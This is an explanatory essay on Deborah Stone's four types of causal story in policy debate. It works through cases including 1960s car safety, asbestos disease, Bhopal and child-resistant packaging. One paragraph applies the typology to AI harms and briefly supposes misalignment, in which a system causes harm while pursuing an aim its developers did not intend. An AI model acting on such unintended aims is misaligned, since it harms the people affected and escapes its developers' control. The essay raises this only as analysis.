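# Causal stories and the politics of problem definition

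## Why the cause of a problem is disputed in politics

Problem definition is the process by which people come to describe a bad condition as a public problem, with a cause, someone responsible and a possible remedy. It happens early in policymaking, before any legislature considers a bill. In 1989 the American political scientist Deborah Stone argued that conflict at this stage is largely about cause. Companies, campaigners, officials and victims offer rival accounts of how a harm came about, and they fight hard because the prevailing account determines who must answer for the harm and what government may do about it.

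Stone called these accounts causal stories. A causal story can be true and rest on excellent evidence, but unlike a plain finding about causes, it also assigns responsibility, openly or by implication. Stone sorted causal stories into four types (accidental, mechanical, intentional and inadvertent), according to whether someone guided the action and whether someone intended the result.

### Conditions and problems

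People put up with many bad things without expecting government to act on them. John Kingdon, the political scientist who wrote the standard account of how issues reach the American federal government, called these things conditions. He wrote that conditions become problems "when we come to believe that we should do something about them" (quoted in Knaggård 2013, *Framing the Problem*). This definition does not mention severity, so a condition can kill thousands of people a year without becoming a problem if everyone regards the deaths as unavoidable.

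Few conditions become problems, partly because officials can pay serious attention to only so many subjects at a time. This literature calls the list of those subjects the agenda. Kingdon described three ways a condition gets noticed. An indicator, which is a number officials routinely collect, may worsen. A focusing event, such as an accident or a crisis, may draw everyone's attention at once. Or officials may learn through feedback that an existing programme is failing.

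Attention to a problem is not enough to produce a law. Kingdon described three largely separate streams: problems, policy proposals, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and public mood. A change in policy becomes likely when all three meet in a short "window of opportunity". Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that advocates may need to have a solution ready before anyone in power cares about the problem, since attention often moves on before officials can work out options from scratch. Problems without a workable solution tend to drop off the agenda. An adopted policy can still disappoint, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points to the gap that often opens between the policy and its outcome.

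Knaggård objects that in Kingdon's account problems seem to simply appear out of indicators and events, when somebody has to interpret the number or the disaster and persuade others of that interpretation. She studied Swedish and international climate policy from 1975 to 2007 and found that the people who did this well had access to policymakers, credibility and persistence. One of them was Bert Bolin, a professor of meteorology with strong connections to Sweden's Social Democratic government. The quality of the knowledge also mattered, but she does not think it was the only factor, or even the main one, in whose interpretation was accepted.

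### Stone's argument

Stone had already proposed that the interpreter adds a particular kind of cause. On her account, a condition becomes a problem when people stop seeing it as fate and come to see it as "caused by human actions and amenable to human intervention" (on the first page of her article). *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse* (Guber and Bosso, 2012) treats this view as common ground among scholars today. Its examples come from the environment, where people readily assume that bad events just happen. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) attributed damage to plants and animals to pollution and the overuse of insecticides, which gave the public somebody to hold to account.

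Stone's test is stricter than Kingdon's in requiring a human cause. Nobody causes a hurricane, but governments spend money on hurricanes, and on Kingdon's definition that is enough to make one a problem. On Stone's, it becomes a problem once somebody attributes the harm to a human failing, as critics did in 2005 when they traced the flooding of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina to inadequate flood defences and an inept official response. However, governments send relief after a storm whether or not anyone has found a culprit, so a human cause is probably not a strict requirement for government action. It matters much more when someone wants government to make another party change its conduct.

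Stone disputed the idea that politicians receive the cause of a problem from analysts. In a passage that Guber and Bosso quote at length, Stone writes that political actors "do not simply accept causal models that are given from science" or from anywhere else. They compose a description of a harm, attribute it to the actions of other people or organisations, and on that basis claim a right to call on government to stop it. Kingdon had already challenged the assumption that analysts first find a cause and politicians then choose a remedy to fit, since in his account solutions often come before problems.

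In the same passage Stone goes further and denies that conditions have any inherent properties that make people more or less likely to see them as problems. That is hard to accept in full. The research that Guber and Bosso survey suggests that an advocate's framing works best on unfamiliar, technical subjects and poorly on those where people have had years to form opinions. It also fails when it clashes with what the audience already believes, and an appealing rival account can cancel much of its effect. Advocates therefore have less freedom to define problems than Stone's claim implies, though they may have considerable freedom on new, technical subjects.

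The argument appeared as "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", on pages 281 to 300 of the Summer 1989 issue of *Political Science Quarterly*. Stone's article (2022) is reprinted in the anthology *Princeton Readings in American Politics*. Many students know the argument from her textbook, *Policy Paradox*, which W. W. Norton published in a 1997 edition and she revised again in 2002. The textbook has been translated into five languages and won the American Political Science Association's Aaron Wildavsky Award for its lasting contribution to policy studies, according to Hachette Book Group's author page, *Deborah Stone*. The typology has spread more widely than the argument behind it. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter for students, takes the four types from the 2002 edition and advises policy designers to establish causality early if they want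 a policy to last. The advice is sensible, but closer to the orderly view than to Stone's attack on it.

### Drivers, cars and the law of 1966

American car safety is a good example of a condition becoming a problem, because the accepted cause of crashes changed while the physical facts hardly did. Within twenty-five years of the first known fatal crash, cars had become the leading cause of accidental death in the United States. According to 99% Invisible's *The Nut Behind the Wheel*, Americans blamed the deaths on careless drivers, the "nut" of the title. Car advertisements promoted styling, and those that mentioned safety criticized reckless motorists and poor sports.

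Road safety policy followed from the presumed cause of crashes. *Road manslaughter* (2009), an article on road deaths around the world, describes educating road users, who were assumed to lack knowledge and skill, as the usual first response. Training, tests and licences came next. This outlook dominated in the United States until the 1960s. The Berkeley Media Studies Group, in a memo on traffic hazards (BMSG, 2004), judges that the money spent on making drivers safe brought disappointing results.

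Another explanation, the car's design, was available for most of that time. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* (2014) records that in the 1930s two American physicians, Claire Straith and C. J. Strickland, were urging carmakers to fit seat belts and padded dashboards. Hugh DeHaven, a researcher who had studied how people survive falls from great heights, argued that what happens to a body in a crash is a predictable result of the car's design. In 1953 he began a year-long study with the Indiana State Police, using their photographs and reports from doctors and coroners to work out which parts of a car did the most harm. According to 99% Invisible, the worst were hard dashboards, sharp-edged steel knobs and rigid steering columns, which often impaled the driver.

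DeHaven's results did not change federal law in the 1950s, which suggests that politicians do not simply act on causes as analysts find them. Washington Monthly reports that safety experts had been working towards the design explanation for about twenty years before the public absorbed it.

The public learned about the dangers of car design from Ralph Nader. One year out of Harvard Law School, he published a magazine piece on car safety, now available as *The Article That Launched the Consumer-Rights Movement*. It quoted a physician who compared the carmakers' design policy to withholding a known method of saving lives. Nader expanded the piece into a 1965 book, *Unsafe at Any Speed: The Designed-In Dangers of the American Automobile*. Its best-known target was the Corvair, a General Motors car with a reputation for rolling over. In an extract that a public health journal later reprinted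 (Nader, 2011), he called the Corvair "a tragedy, not a blunder" and blamed it overwhelmingly on cutting corners to save money.

Calling the Corvair's design a blunder would have accused General Motors only of an engineering mistake. Nader wanted to show that senior management was responsible, as he recalls in GOOD's *An Unreasonable Car*: "I was ascribing intentions at the highest level for the bad design." The company could not then blame a worker who had come in after a drunken weekend and done a sloppy job. He says a better suspension might have cost three or four dollars a car, and somebody senior had multiplied that by a million Corvairs. The title of his book, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, also challenged the older account that blamed drivers. Tedlow and Hundt (1992), in *Cars and Carnage*, read it as an attack on the industry's claim that people, not cars, kill people, since careful driving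 cannot remove the danger if a car is unsafe at any speed.

General Motors then sent investigators to look for damaging information about Nader, which ended up helping him. He sued the company and took his case to Congress (The Truth About Cars, *Ralph Nader*, 2016). Senator Warren Magnuson held hearings on car safety, and in 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act and the Highway Safety Act. Manufacturers now had to meet federal standards for the vehicles they sold. The first head of the new federal safety agency was a physician, William Haddon, according to EBSCO's reference article on Nader's book.

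A sceptic could reply that Congress acted because more people were dying. The toll was certainly terrible: 47,700 deaths and more than 4 million injuries in 1964, in a population of 190 million, by the figures in The Common Reader's *Corvairs Do Not Exist Anymore*. But the figures that Tedlow and Hundt cite make severity a poor explanation on its own. In 1947 American traffic killed 8.8 people for every 100 million miles driven. By 1961 the rate had fallen to 5.2, and over the next four years it crept up to 5.5. Congress passed its law at a death rate well over a third lower than the one it had lived with in 1947. (Americans were driving more, so a falling rate per mile can hide a rising count of the dead, and voters may well respond to the count.)

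Other things had changed besides the publication of Nader's book, however. Tedlow and Hundt report that some observers credit the law to the rising rate of accidents and injuries in the early 1960s, along with new state rules and federal purchasing requirements that were already putting pressure on manufacturers. The spying affair must have helped too. Kingdon could easily have explained the law, since there was a worsening indicator, a scandal and a solution that engineers had ready. The case also fits Stone's thesis, because the law regulated manufacturers after Nader had persuaded the public to blame them. But one case with so many things happening at once is not enough to determine how much his causal story contributed.

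Blaming the manufacturer also left out some causes. Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015) reports the sociologist Itai Vardi's argument that federal agencies went on to treat road deaths as the result of individual mistakes or mechanical failures, and that the Nader-era reforms encouraged them to. This view omitted street design, the lack of other ways to travel and a culture of speed. Driver error also remained a rival explanation to mechanical defects. According to Tedlow and Hundt, a federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that the government had failed to prove a defect in some General Motors cars whose rear wheels locked, partly because driver error could have accounted for the complaints.

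Harms involving AI systems invite the same kind of dispute, because a user, a developer and a machine that chooses its own steps may all have contributed. Such a harm can be read as misuse, in which a person deliberately used the system to do harm; as an accident, in which the system did harm that no one meant, through error, poor design or poor deployment; or as misalignment, in which the system did harm while pursuing an aim its developers did not intend. Stone's typology is useful here because it separates what someone did from what they meant, and the three readings differ on both.

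## The four types of causal story

Stone asks whether someone guided the action and whether someone intended the result. The answers give four types of causal story, shown in this grid with examples from her work.

| | Someone intended the result | No one intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause: machines, trained animals, brainwashed people, officials who follow rules by rote | Accidental cause: weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |
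| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause: assault, oppression, conspiracies that work | Inadvertent cause: unforeseen side effects, neglect, carelessness, omission |

"Unguided," the label for the top row, is a slightly odd word that means whoever or whatever directly did the harm had no will of its own. Someone else may still have been acting through the machine or the official, as in the mechanical cell.

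Stone drew here on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who had distinguished natural from social ways of explaining events. People feel they understand a storm once they can describe how a cold front met a warm one, but they don't feel they understand a burglary until they know who did it and why. The difference matters in practice because threats, bribes and persuasion might change what a burglar does but have no effect on the weather. But many harms that nobody wanted result partly from purposeful actions, so asking only whether people were involved would not be enough to sort them.

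### Accidental causes

An accidental cause has no will guiding it and no intended result, so strictly speaking nobody is acting. Stone's standard examples are floods, droughts, earthquakes and hurricanes. She also includes whatever a culture attributes to fate, such as a person's looks, some aspects of health, or the luck of buying a house just before prices rise.

This is much narrower than the ordinary meaning of "accident". Most people would say that a hiker who drops a lit cigarette in a dry forest has caused a fire by accident. On Stone's grid that fire has an inadvertent cause, because the hiker acted carelessly. Maricopa Community Colleges list fires among the accidental causes, which is right for a fire started by lightning but wrong for the hiker's fire and for arson. Knowing the kind of harm is therefore not enough to choose a cell.

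What people regard as fate also changes as they learn to prevent harm. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage that applies Stone's typology, finds that in the first years after the measles vaccine arrived, journalists presented the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. But once a vaccine exists, a case of measles usually means that somebody did not offer, pay for or accept the vaccine, and journalists soon began to write about those people instead.

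### Intentional causes

In an intentional cause, someone acts on purpose and gets the result they wanted. Assault and oppression are clear examples. Stone also includes successful conspiracies and government programmes, because the category covers any intended result, whether good or bad. In politics, intentional stories are usually accusations, and often include the charge that the culprits hid what they were doing.

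Examples for this cell are often less clear than they look. Maricopa's chapter offers companies that chose profit over controlling pollution, and cigarette manufacturers that kept selling after they had evidence of harm. A cigarette company wants to sell cigarettes, but it does not want its customers to get cancer, since it presumably loses sales when they die. The chapter can count these cases as intentional because it defines the type as knowingly causing harm, which is a weaker condition than meaning to cause it.

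The measles study also uses the intentional cell loosely. In the last phase of coverage it describes, journalists told a story of intentional cause about individuals who deliberately spread or believed misinformation about vaccines. Someone who invents a false claim about a vaccine may well be acting deliberately, but a parent who believes the claim and refuses the vaccine to protect a child does not intend anyone to catch measles. On a strict reading of the grid, that parent belongs under inadvertent causes.

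### Inadvertent causes

An inadvertent cause is a purposeful action with an unintended result. This type includes well-meant policies with bad side effects. Maricopa's chapter gives the example of the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, an American law that aimed to close gaps in achievement between groups. Its emphasis on bringing all pupils up to a general standard in reading and mathematics drew money away from programmes for gifted children, and teachers who taught to the test neglected art, history and music.

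A harm can also belong in the inadvertent cell because of ignorance. Stone describes a familiar account of poverty and disease in which poor people do not understand how their own choices hurt them. She regards this as the liberal way of blaming the victim. In the conservative version, the victims understand well enough and choose the condition anyway, which puts the harm in the intentional cell. The measles coverage does not fit this pairing very well. Journalists at two newspapers with divergent politics told both the inadvertent and the intentional story, and vaccination policy became more liberal as their stories grew more conservative in Stone's sense. Two newspapers and one disease cannot refute a general tendency, but they suggest that a storyteller's politics are a poor guide to which cell the story falls in.

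Carelessness is the most common inadvertent story. Stone's example of workplace safety shows how easily the same hazard, such as a broken guard on a machine, can be blamed on carelessness or on something worse. Managers say that workers know the dangers but leave off their protective gear because the job is quicker without it. Unions say that managers understand the hazards but fail to maintain equipment, hoping to keep production up without anyone getting hurt. Both stories blame carelessness, but by different people. More radical unionists say that managers knowingly skimp on safety for profit.

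Omission and unavoidable ignorance are both hard to classify. Stone puts neglect and omission under purposeful action, but a mechanic who forgets to tighten a bolt did not leave it loose on purpose. The placement only makes sense if "purposeful" covers the whole job the mechanic agreed to do. If engineers followed the best knowledge of their time and a part failed for reasons no one yet understood, calling the failure inadvertent seems harsh, and "accidental" seems more natural. In practice, people dispute what the engineers could have found out with reasonable effort.

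### Mechanical causes

In a mechanical cause, somebody intends the result, but something or someone else carries it out without exercising a will of their own. Stone says in the 2002 edition of her textbook, as quoted in Maricopa's chapter, that such causes include things "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". (She had trained animals in mind, though the wording now also brings AI systems to mind.) A landmine, for example, can kill whoever steps on it, as the people who laid it intended, years after they have left.

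Stone also lists machines that run amok under accidental causes, such as a car that careens out of control or a medical scanner that crushes the patient inside it. A machine is a mechanical cause when it produces a result that somebody built or set it to produce, and an accidental cause when it malfunctions and nobody wanted the result.

This leaves out a common kind of machine, one that works as its designers planned but does harm they did not foresee. The textbook version of her table seems to put it in the mechanical cell, which lists machines that perform as designed but cause harm. The designers intended the performance and not the harm, however, so the answer to Stone's second question is no. The harm looks like an unforeseen side effect of a purposeful design, which is an inadvertent cause. Where the machine belongs in the table depends on whether "the result" means what the machine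 does or what happens to people because of it.

Maricopa's example shows how easily readers can mistake "mechanical" for "involving machinery". In 2018 Hawaii sent residents a false emergency alert about an incoming ballistic missile. Human error caused the alert, and officials blamed the slow correction on a flaw in the alert system. The chapter classifies this as a mechanical cause, but nobody built the system to frighten people or keep them frightened. The false alert had an inadvertent cause. The slow correction had an accidental cause if the system malfunctioned, and an inadvertent one if somebody designed it badly.

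People can fill the machine's role. The usual example is an official who applies a policy to the letter when a little discretion would have avoided the harm. Somebody who tells this story treats the official as an instrument and looks for whoever made the policy. The weak point is the claim that the official had no choice, because officials often have more freedom than they admit. Their superiors can also exaggerate that freedom. Stone recognized that people argue about how much control one person has over another.

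### Calculated risk

A firm may know from statistics that its product will hurt some people, without knowing whom, and sell it anyway. Stone calls this a calculated risk and places it between inadvertent and intentional causes. Although the firm does not want the injuries, it acts purposefully and cannot claim that they were a surprise.

A little arithmetic shows why large numbers create the difficulty. Suppose that a cheap part gives each car a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing somebody, and that the manufacturer sells a million cars. For any single buyer the risk is tiny. For the manufacturer, the expected number of deaths is

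1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,

and if the cars fail independently, the probability that nobody dies is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The manufacturer can honestly say that it did not expect any particular car to kill anyone. It cannot honestly say that it expected no deaths.

Ford produced a notorious calculation of this kind in 1973, when the company was arguing with federal regulators over a rule about fuel leaks. Its analysts estimated that the changes would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. They valued a death at $200,000, a serious burn at $67,000 and a vehicle at $700, so the benefit came to

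180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million.

The changes would cost $11 on each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. The document was weaker evidence against Ford than many readers believed after the journalist Mark Dowie wrote about it in 1977. They took it as proof that Ford had decided to let drivers of one model, the Pinto, burn to death. But the figures concerned cars across the whole American fleet that leaked fuel when they rolled over, while the complaint about the Pinto was that its fuel tank ruptured when another car hit it from behind. The value of a life was also close to one that the regulators had published. Still, the document is a clear case of people counting a harm in advance, pricing it and arguing for accepting it.

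Criminal lawyers have finer categories for this middle ground. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American state law, distinguishes four states of mind. A person acts purposely if they consciously aim at the result, and knowingly if they are practically certain that it will follow. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not. Purpose corresponds to Stone's intentional cell, negligence to her inadvertent one, and both knowledge and recklessness to calculated risk. The imaginary carmaker comes close to knowing that somebody will die, but it is at most reckless towards each individual buyer.

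Ordinary people seem to resolve the ambiguity against the firm. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and wants the profits. Eighty-two percent said that he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people heard a version in which the programme would help the environment and the chairman was just as indifferent, and only 23 percent said that he helped it intentionally. The sample was small, at 78 people, but the difference is large. It suggests that an accuser who can prove that a firm foresaw harm may not need to prove that anyone aimed to cause it.

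### One disease in four cells

Asbestos disease can go in any of the four cells. Manufacturers put asbestos, a heat-resistant fibrous mineral, into insulation, textiles and brake linings for most of the twentieth century. Inhaled fibres scar the lungs and cause lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and abdomen. The largest American producer, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982, facing more than 16,000 lawsuits.

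For a long time, people could reasonably see asbestos disease as bad luck, which is the accidental story. *Coping with insidious injuries* (Calhoun and Hiller, 1988) describes four features that can obscure the cause of an injury, and asbestos disease has all of them. The illness may appear only long after exposure, and it may strike only some of those exposed. The exposure may raise the risk of a disease that also has other causes. And the victims may be scattered across the country, unable to compare their experiences. A retired insulation worker with lung cancer who had smoked for thirty years, and whose former workmates were healthy, had little reason to suspect his employer.

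The inadvertent story is that the manufacturers sold asbestos in good faith and did not understand the danger. This story had some support. Doctors had published case reports since the early 1900s, but with little information on how much dust their patients had breathed. A 1938 study of American asbestos textile factories influenced public health policy but placed no legal duty on employers. Manville argued that nobody knew of the danger to insulation workers, who handled finished products outside the factories, until Irving Selikoff published his research on them in 1964.

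Courts could find against a company without rejecting all of that. According to Regulation's *Manville and Product Liability* (1982), published in the year of the bankruptcy, a worker had to show that Manville supplied the asbestos that hurt him and that the product was defective, which in these cases meant that the company had failed to test it properly or to warn people about it. A failure to test is still an inadvertent cause, but it makes the company's ignorance a fault. The defence could also argue inadvertent cause, with the worker as the careless party. A worker who had known about the risk could sometimes lose his claim altogether, and one who had made his illness worse by smoking might receive less.

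The companies' own files supported a much harsher account. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of another asbestos firm, wrote to Manville's lawyer that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better off they would be, and the lawyer agreed. In 1949 Kenneth Smith, a Manville doctor in Canada, reported on workers whose X-rays showed lung changes but who were not yet disabled. He advised against telling them, so that they could work in peace and the company could benefit from their experience. People who base their account on these documents say that the managers knew of the danger and concealed it, and most would call that an intentional cause.

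Yet even here nobody wanted the disease, though the managers had good reason to expect it. They intended to keep selling, keep their workers and stay silent. So the intentional label fits the concealment well, while the deaths are closer to a calculated risk.

The mechanical story shifts attention to intermediaries who carry out somebody else's purpose. A foreman sends men into the dustiest room in the factory because the production schedule requires it. A clerk files the X-rays and tells nobody, because that is the policy. The listener should look up the hierarchy to find out whose purpose they are serving. The story relieves the foreman of blame, perhaps too readily if he could see the dust and hear the coughing. It also depends on the intentional story, since there has to be a manager who wanted the result. If head office was ignorant as well, there was no harmful purpose for the foreman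 to carry out, and the whole company belongs in the inadvertent cell.

### Complex causes

Social scientists often reject all of these stories as too simple. Stone discusses three kinds of complex cause that they offer instead. In all three, no single agent has control.

One is the complex system. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies have both parts that interact in unexpected ways and processes that leave little time to intervene, so serious failures are bound to happen eventually. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, and a light in the control room showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.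 The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Each failure was fairly ordinary, but no one in the control room could see how they interacted.

An institutional cause is a web of large, long-established organizations with ingrained habits. Stone's example is the American military's tendency to buy weapons that cost far too much. The armed services want an edge over any possible enemy, and over each other. New weapons take years to develop, which encourages planners to specify technology that does not exist yet. Officers and contractors benefit from big programmes, so replacing one general or contractor would change very little.

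Historical causes are similar but work over generations. People with the power to end a problem often benefit from the arrangements that produce it, and they help choose and educate their successors. The people who suffer from it may not believe anything can change, and may depend on the same arrangements for their living. The pattern then continues without anyone deciding that it should.

Stone thought explanations like these were weak in politics. They give people no single point of control, no plausible candidate to take responsibility and no obvious way to fix the problem. They resemble accidental causes in this respect, because a harm that emerges from a whole system seems to be nobody's doing. American road safety fits this quite well, since the accounts that left out street design and a culture of speed did better politically than the ones that included them.

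The argument is persuasive as a general tendency, but it has exceptions. In 1999 a British public inquiry examined the police response to the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whom a white gang had killed in London. It concluded that institutional racism in the Metropolitan Police had contributed to the failures of the investigation. It defined institutional racism as a collective failure of an organization, which could appear in thoughtlessness and unwitting prejudice as well as in policy. Although this was a complex cause, Parliament responded with the Race Relations (Amendment) Act 2000, which extended discrimination law to police work and gave public bodies a duty to promote racial equality. Stone could fairly reply that the inquiry had named a particular police force, headed by a commissioner, and so had provided the point of control that complex accounts usually lack.

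Complex explanations are also open to a moral objection, because they can excuse people who are responsible. Calhoun and Hiller associate insidious injuries with the growing scale of social organization and with complex and dangerous new technologies, which sounds like a complex cause. But they deny that such impersonal forces are the whole explanation. Individuals were involved too, such as whoever read the X-rays at Manville.

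### Do the cells overlap?

The difficulties so far come from treating intention as either present or absent, when it has degrees. Another objection is that most events involve several people, and an event's cell in the grid depends on which person one picks.

In the Bhopal disaster of December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant belonging to Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary and killed thousands of people. Water had got into a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. Union Carbide said that a disgruntled employee had put it there to spoil the contents, which would make his act intentional, though on the company's account he did not mean to kill anyone. Other investigators thought that workers had let the water in while washing out pipes, which would make the cause inadvertent. Managers had earlier shut down the refrigeration unit that kept the tank cool, a decision that looks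 like carelessness or a calculated risk depending on what they understood about the chemical. Several of these claims could be true together, including the claims about sabotage and refrigeration.

Philosophers call picking out one cause among many "causal selection". Hanley (2021), in *What Caused the Bhopal Gas Tragedy?*, notes that scientists do it regularly, as does everyone else in daily life. It is not necessarily a distortion, since an engineer who wants to make the next tank safer has good reason to concentrate on the refrigeration, and a detective on whoever attached the hose. But the grid is useful only after this selection, so anyone who expects "the cause" of Bhopal to fit in a single cell must first choose which cause to classify.

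The mechanical and intentional cells overlap for a related reason. Every mechanical cause has a person behind it who, considered alone, acted on purpose and got the result they wanted. A commander who orders a massacre is an intentional cause, but the same massacre becomes a mechanical cause when the storyteller starts from soldiers who supposedly had no choice. Both versions may describe the commander in the same way.

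The best defense of Stone's typology is that it classifies claims rather than events, so Bhopal doesn't have to belong to a single cell. Each claim concerns a particular agent, action and result. "A saboteur put water in the tank to ruin the chemical" and "managers switched off the refrigeration without realizing the danger" can therefore go in different cells without inconsistency. Manville's lawyers and its former workers placed the same disease in different cells, but this doesn't count against the typology, because Stone wanted to describe that kind of disagreement.

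This answers the objection about several agents, provided that anyone using the grid says whose action they are classifying and which result they mean. The second condition is easy to overlook. "Manville kept the X-rays secret so that sick men would go on working" describes an intended result. If the sentence continues "and many of them died", it also describes a result that nobody intended. A researcher who codes newspaper stories by type has to decide which result to use, and another researcher could reasonably choose the other.

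The reply is much less effective against the problem of degrees. A widow who says that Manville knew some of its workers would die, and carried on, is making a definite claim about a definite agent. Her claim falls between two cells, because she is saying neither that the company wanted her husband dead nor that it made a mistake. Many of the most serious accusations against companies also fall between two cells.

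## From cause to responsibility to remedy

People argue over which cell a harm belongs in because they expect the answer to have consequences. In Stone's theory, the answer leads to a remedy through several steps. Somebody names a cause, identifies an agent behind it, assigns that agent a duty, chooses an instrument to enforce the duty, and gives someone the authority to use it. Each step involves a choice that the previous one leaves open.

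Politics rarely moves in order from cause to responsibility to remedy. Political scientists used to picture policymaking as a series of stages, and *Causation in Policy Science Knowledge, Power, Meaning, Agency and Context* (2025) describes their assumption that each activity follows the last. Advocates often start with responsibility or a remedy instead. The sequence from cause to remedy is still a useful checklist, because a remedy can fail at any step.

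### The links of the chain

In the 1950s and 1960s, aspirin was one of the most common causes of fatal poisoning among small American children, who liked the sweet, flavoured tablets that manufacturers made for them. Nobody seriously disputed the cause. But knowing that aspirin could kill a child did not settle what to do about it, since the same tablets helped many people with fevers and headaches.

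A poisoning could be attributed to the parent who had left the bottle within reach or to the company that had sold a bottle a two-year-old could open. Both accounts were true of most cases. Congress first acted on the parents' role, establishing an annual National Poison Prevention Week in 1961 to teach families to lock up their medicines. In 1970 it acted on the companies' role by passing the Poison Prevention Packaging Act.

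The new law made the companies change the package, though Congress could instead have made them stop selling flavoured aspirin, print a larger warning or compensate bereaved parents. Each type of container had to pass a test in which 200 children between 42 and 51 months old tried to open it. At least 85 percent of them had to be unable to open it within five minutes, and at least 80 percent still had to fail after an adult had shown them how. Nine out of ten adults had to succeed. Authority went first to the federal health department and in 1973 to the new Consumer Product Safety Commission. In 1996 Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the commission, estimated that child-resistant packaging for prescription medicines had cut deaths among children under five by about 45 percent from the level he would otherwise have expected.

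The aspirin companies were in a better position than parents to prevent the deaths, because a child-resistant cap also protects children whose parents forget to lock the cupboard. Nobody had to prove that the companies were wicked, or even especially careless.

Identifying the agent can be much harder. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women in the hope of preventing miscarriages. Years later, some of their daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug using much the same formula, and few daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken. Each company could therefore reply that the pills had probably come from another company. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let a daughter sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market without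 identifying which company had caused her injury. It made each of them liable for a portion of her damages that matched its share of sales.

A remedy can also fail because the body that adopts it lacks the authority to do so. In 2013, New York City planned to stop restaurants and other outlets from selling sugary drinks in servings larger than sixteen ounces. The textbook chapter *Establishing Causality* uses the plan to show how policymakers pick one cause of a problem that has many, since lack of exercise, poor diet and genetics also contribute to obesity. Some opponents fought the plan on those grounds. New York State's highest court struck it down in 2014 without needing to decide whether sugar causes obesity, ruling that the city's Board of Health had made a policy choice that belonged to the City Council.

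In the case of tobacco, the cause and the agent were well known long before anyone found an effective way to make the agent pay. American juries usually rejected claims by smokers with cancer because they thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, sued the manufacturers to recover the money the state had spent treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. The jurors' objection did not apply to the state, which had not chosen to smoke. Other states copied the suit, and in 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 of them about $206 billion over 25 years. Baumgartner and Jones, political scientists who study abrupt changes in policy, attribute most of the action to Moore's legal theories. They argue that the settlement would not have happened if reformers had had only one place to pursue it. The causal story had changed very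 little, but a different party was telling it in a different court.

### Four political effects

Stone thought that a successful causal story not only assigns responsibility but can also defend or challenge an existing social order, give particular people standing as "fixers" of the problem, and create alliances among those who suffer from the same cause.

Workplace injuries show how causal stories can affect a social order. In 1837 Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver on a Massachusetts railway, lost his right hand when a switchman left a switch in the wrong position and the train derailed. He sued the company. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw ruled against him in 1842, reasoning that a driver's wages already included payment for the danger and that workers were well placed to watch one another. On that account, a careless colleague had caused the injury, and the railway could go on as before. Many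 employers still told a similar story at the start of the twentieth century. In 1910 Crystal Eastman, a lawyer who had investigated 526 deaths at work in one year in the Pittsburgh area, disputed it. She argued that the victims' carelessness could not explain most of the deaths, and that industry should bear the cost of accidents as it did its other costs.

From 1911 onwards, one state after another adopted workers' compensation. Employers paid a fixed scale of benefits for injuries at work, regardless of who had been careless, and workers gave up the right to sue. This challenged the old order, but many large employers supported the compromise because it replaced unpredictable lawsuits with a predictable expense. A causal story that challenges an established order can therefore lead to a remedy that suits those who hold power in it.

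Responsibility, the most familiar of the four effects, can take several forms. The agent may have to stop an activity, carry it on differently, compensate the victims or accept punishment. Accusers often agree on the culprit but disagree about what the culprit should have to do. For example, a family that wants a company to pay for its mother's care may not want a criminal trial that bankrupts the company before it can pay.

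The person expected to fix a problem can change while the harm stays the same. In 2001 Portugal stopped treating possession of small amounts of illegal drugs as a crime, though it remains illegal. Police now send anyone caught with up to ten days' supply to a local panel with members from law, health care and social work, which can refer dependent users to treatment. If the problem is addiction, a judge is no longer the obvious person to solve it. This also gives professions a stake in causal stories. Doctors gain patients and budgets when the public accepts that a habit is a disease, and police forces gain officers when it accepts that the same habit is a crime. That stake doesn't make either group wrong, but it is a reason to check who is offering the explanation.

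Alliances form when people discover that their problems have the same cause. The daughters of women who had taken DES lived all over the United States and had little else in common. Once doctors had traced a rare cancer among them to the drug, the daughters could organize, share medical advice and sue as a group. A causal story may be more necessary for creating alliances than for any of its other effects. A woman with a rare cancer cannot recognize her allies until someone has explained her illness, whereas flood victims can see who else was flooded.

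### The usual remedy for each type

The four types of causal story tend to attract different legal responses. The table lists tendencies, each with a common exception.

| Causal story | Usual legal response | Common exception |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Relief payments and insurance | Governments also tighten building codes after earthquakes |
| Mechanical | Redesign of the machine, or control of whoever gives the orders | Courts may punish a subordinate who obeyed a plainly criminal order |
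| Intentional | Punishment | Victims may prefer to sue for money |
| Inadvertent | Negligence liability, safety standards and education | Prosecutors may charge extreme carelessness as manslaughter |

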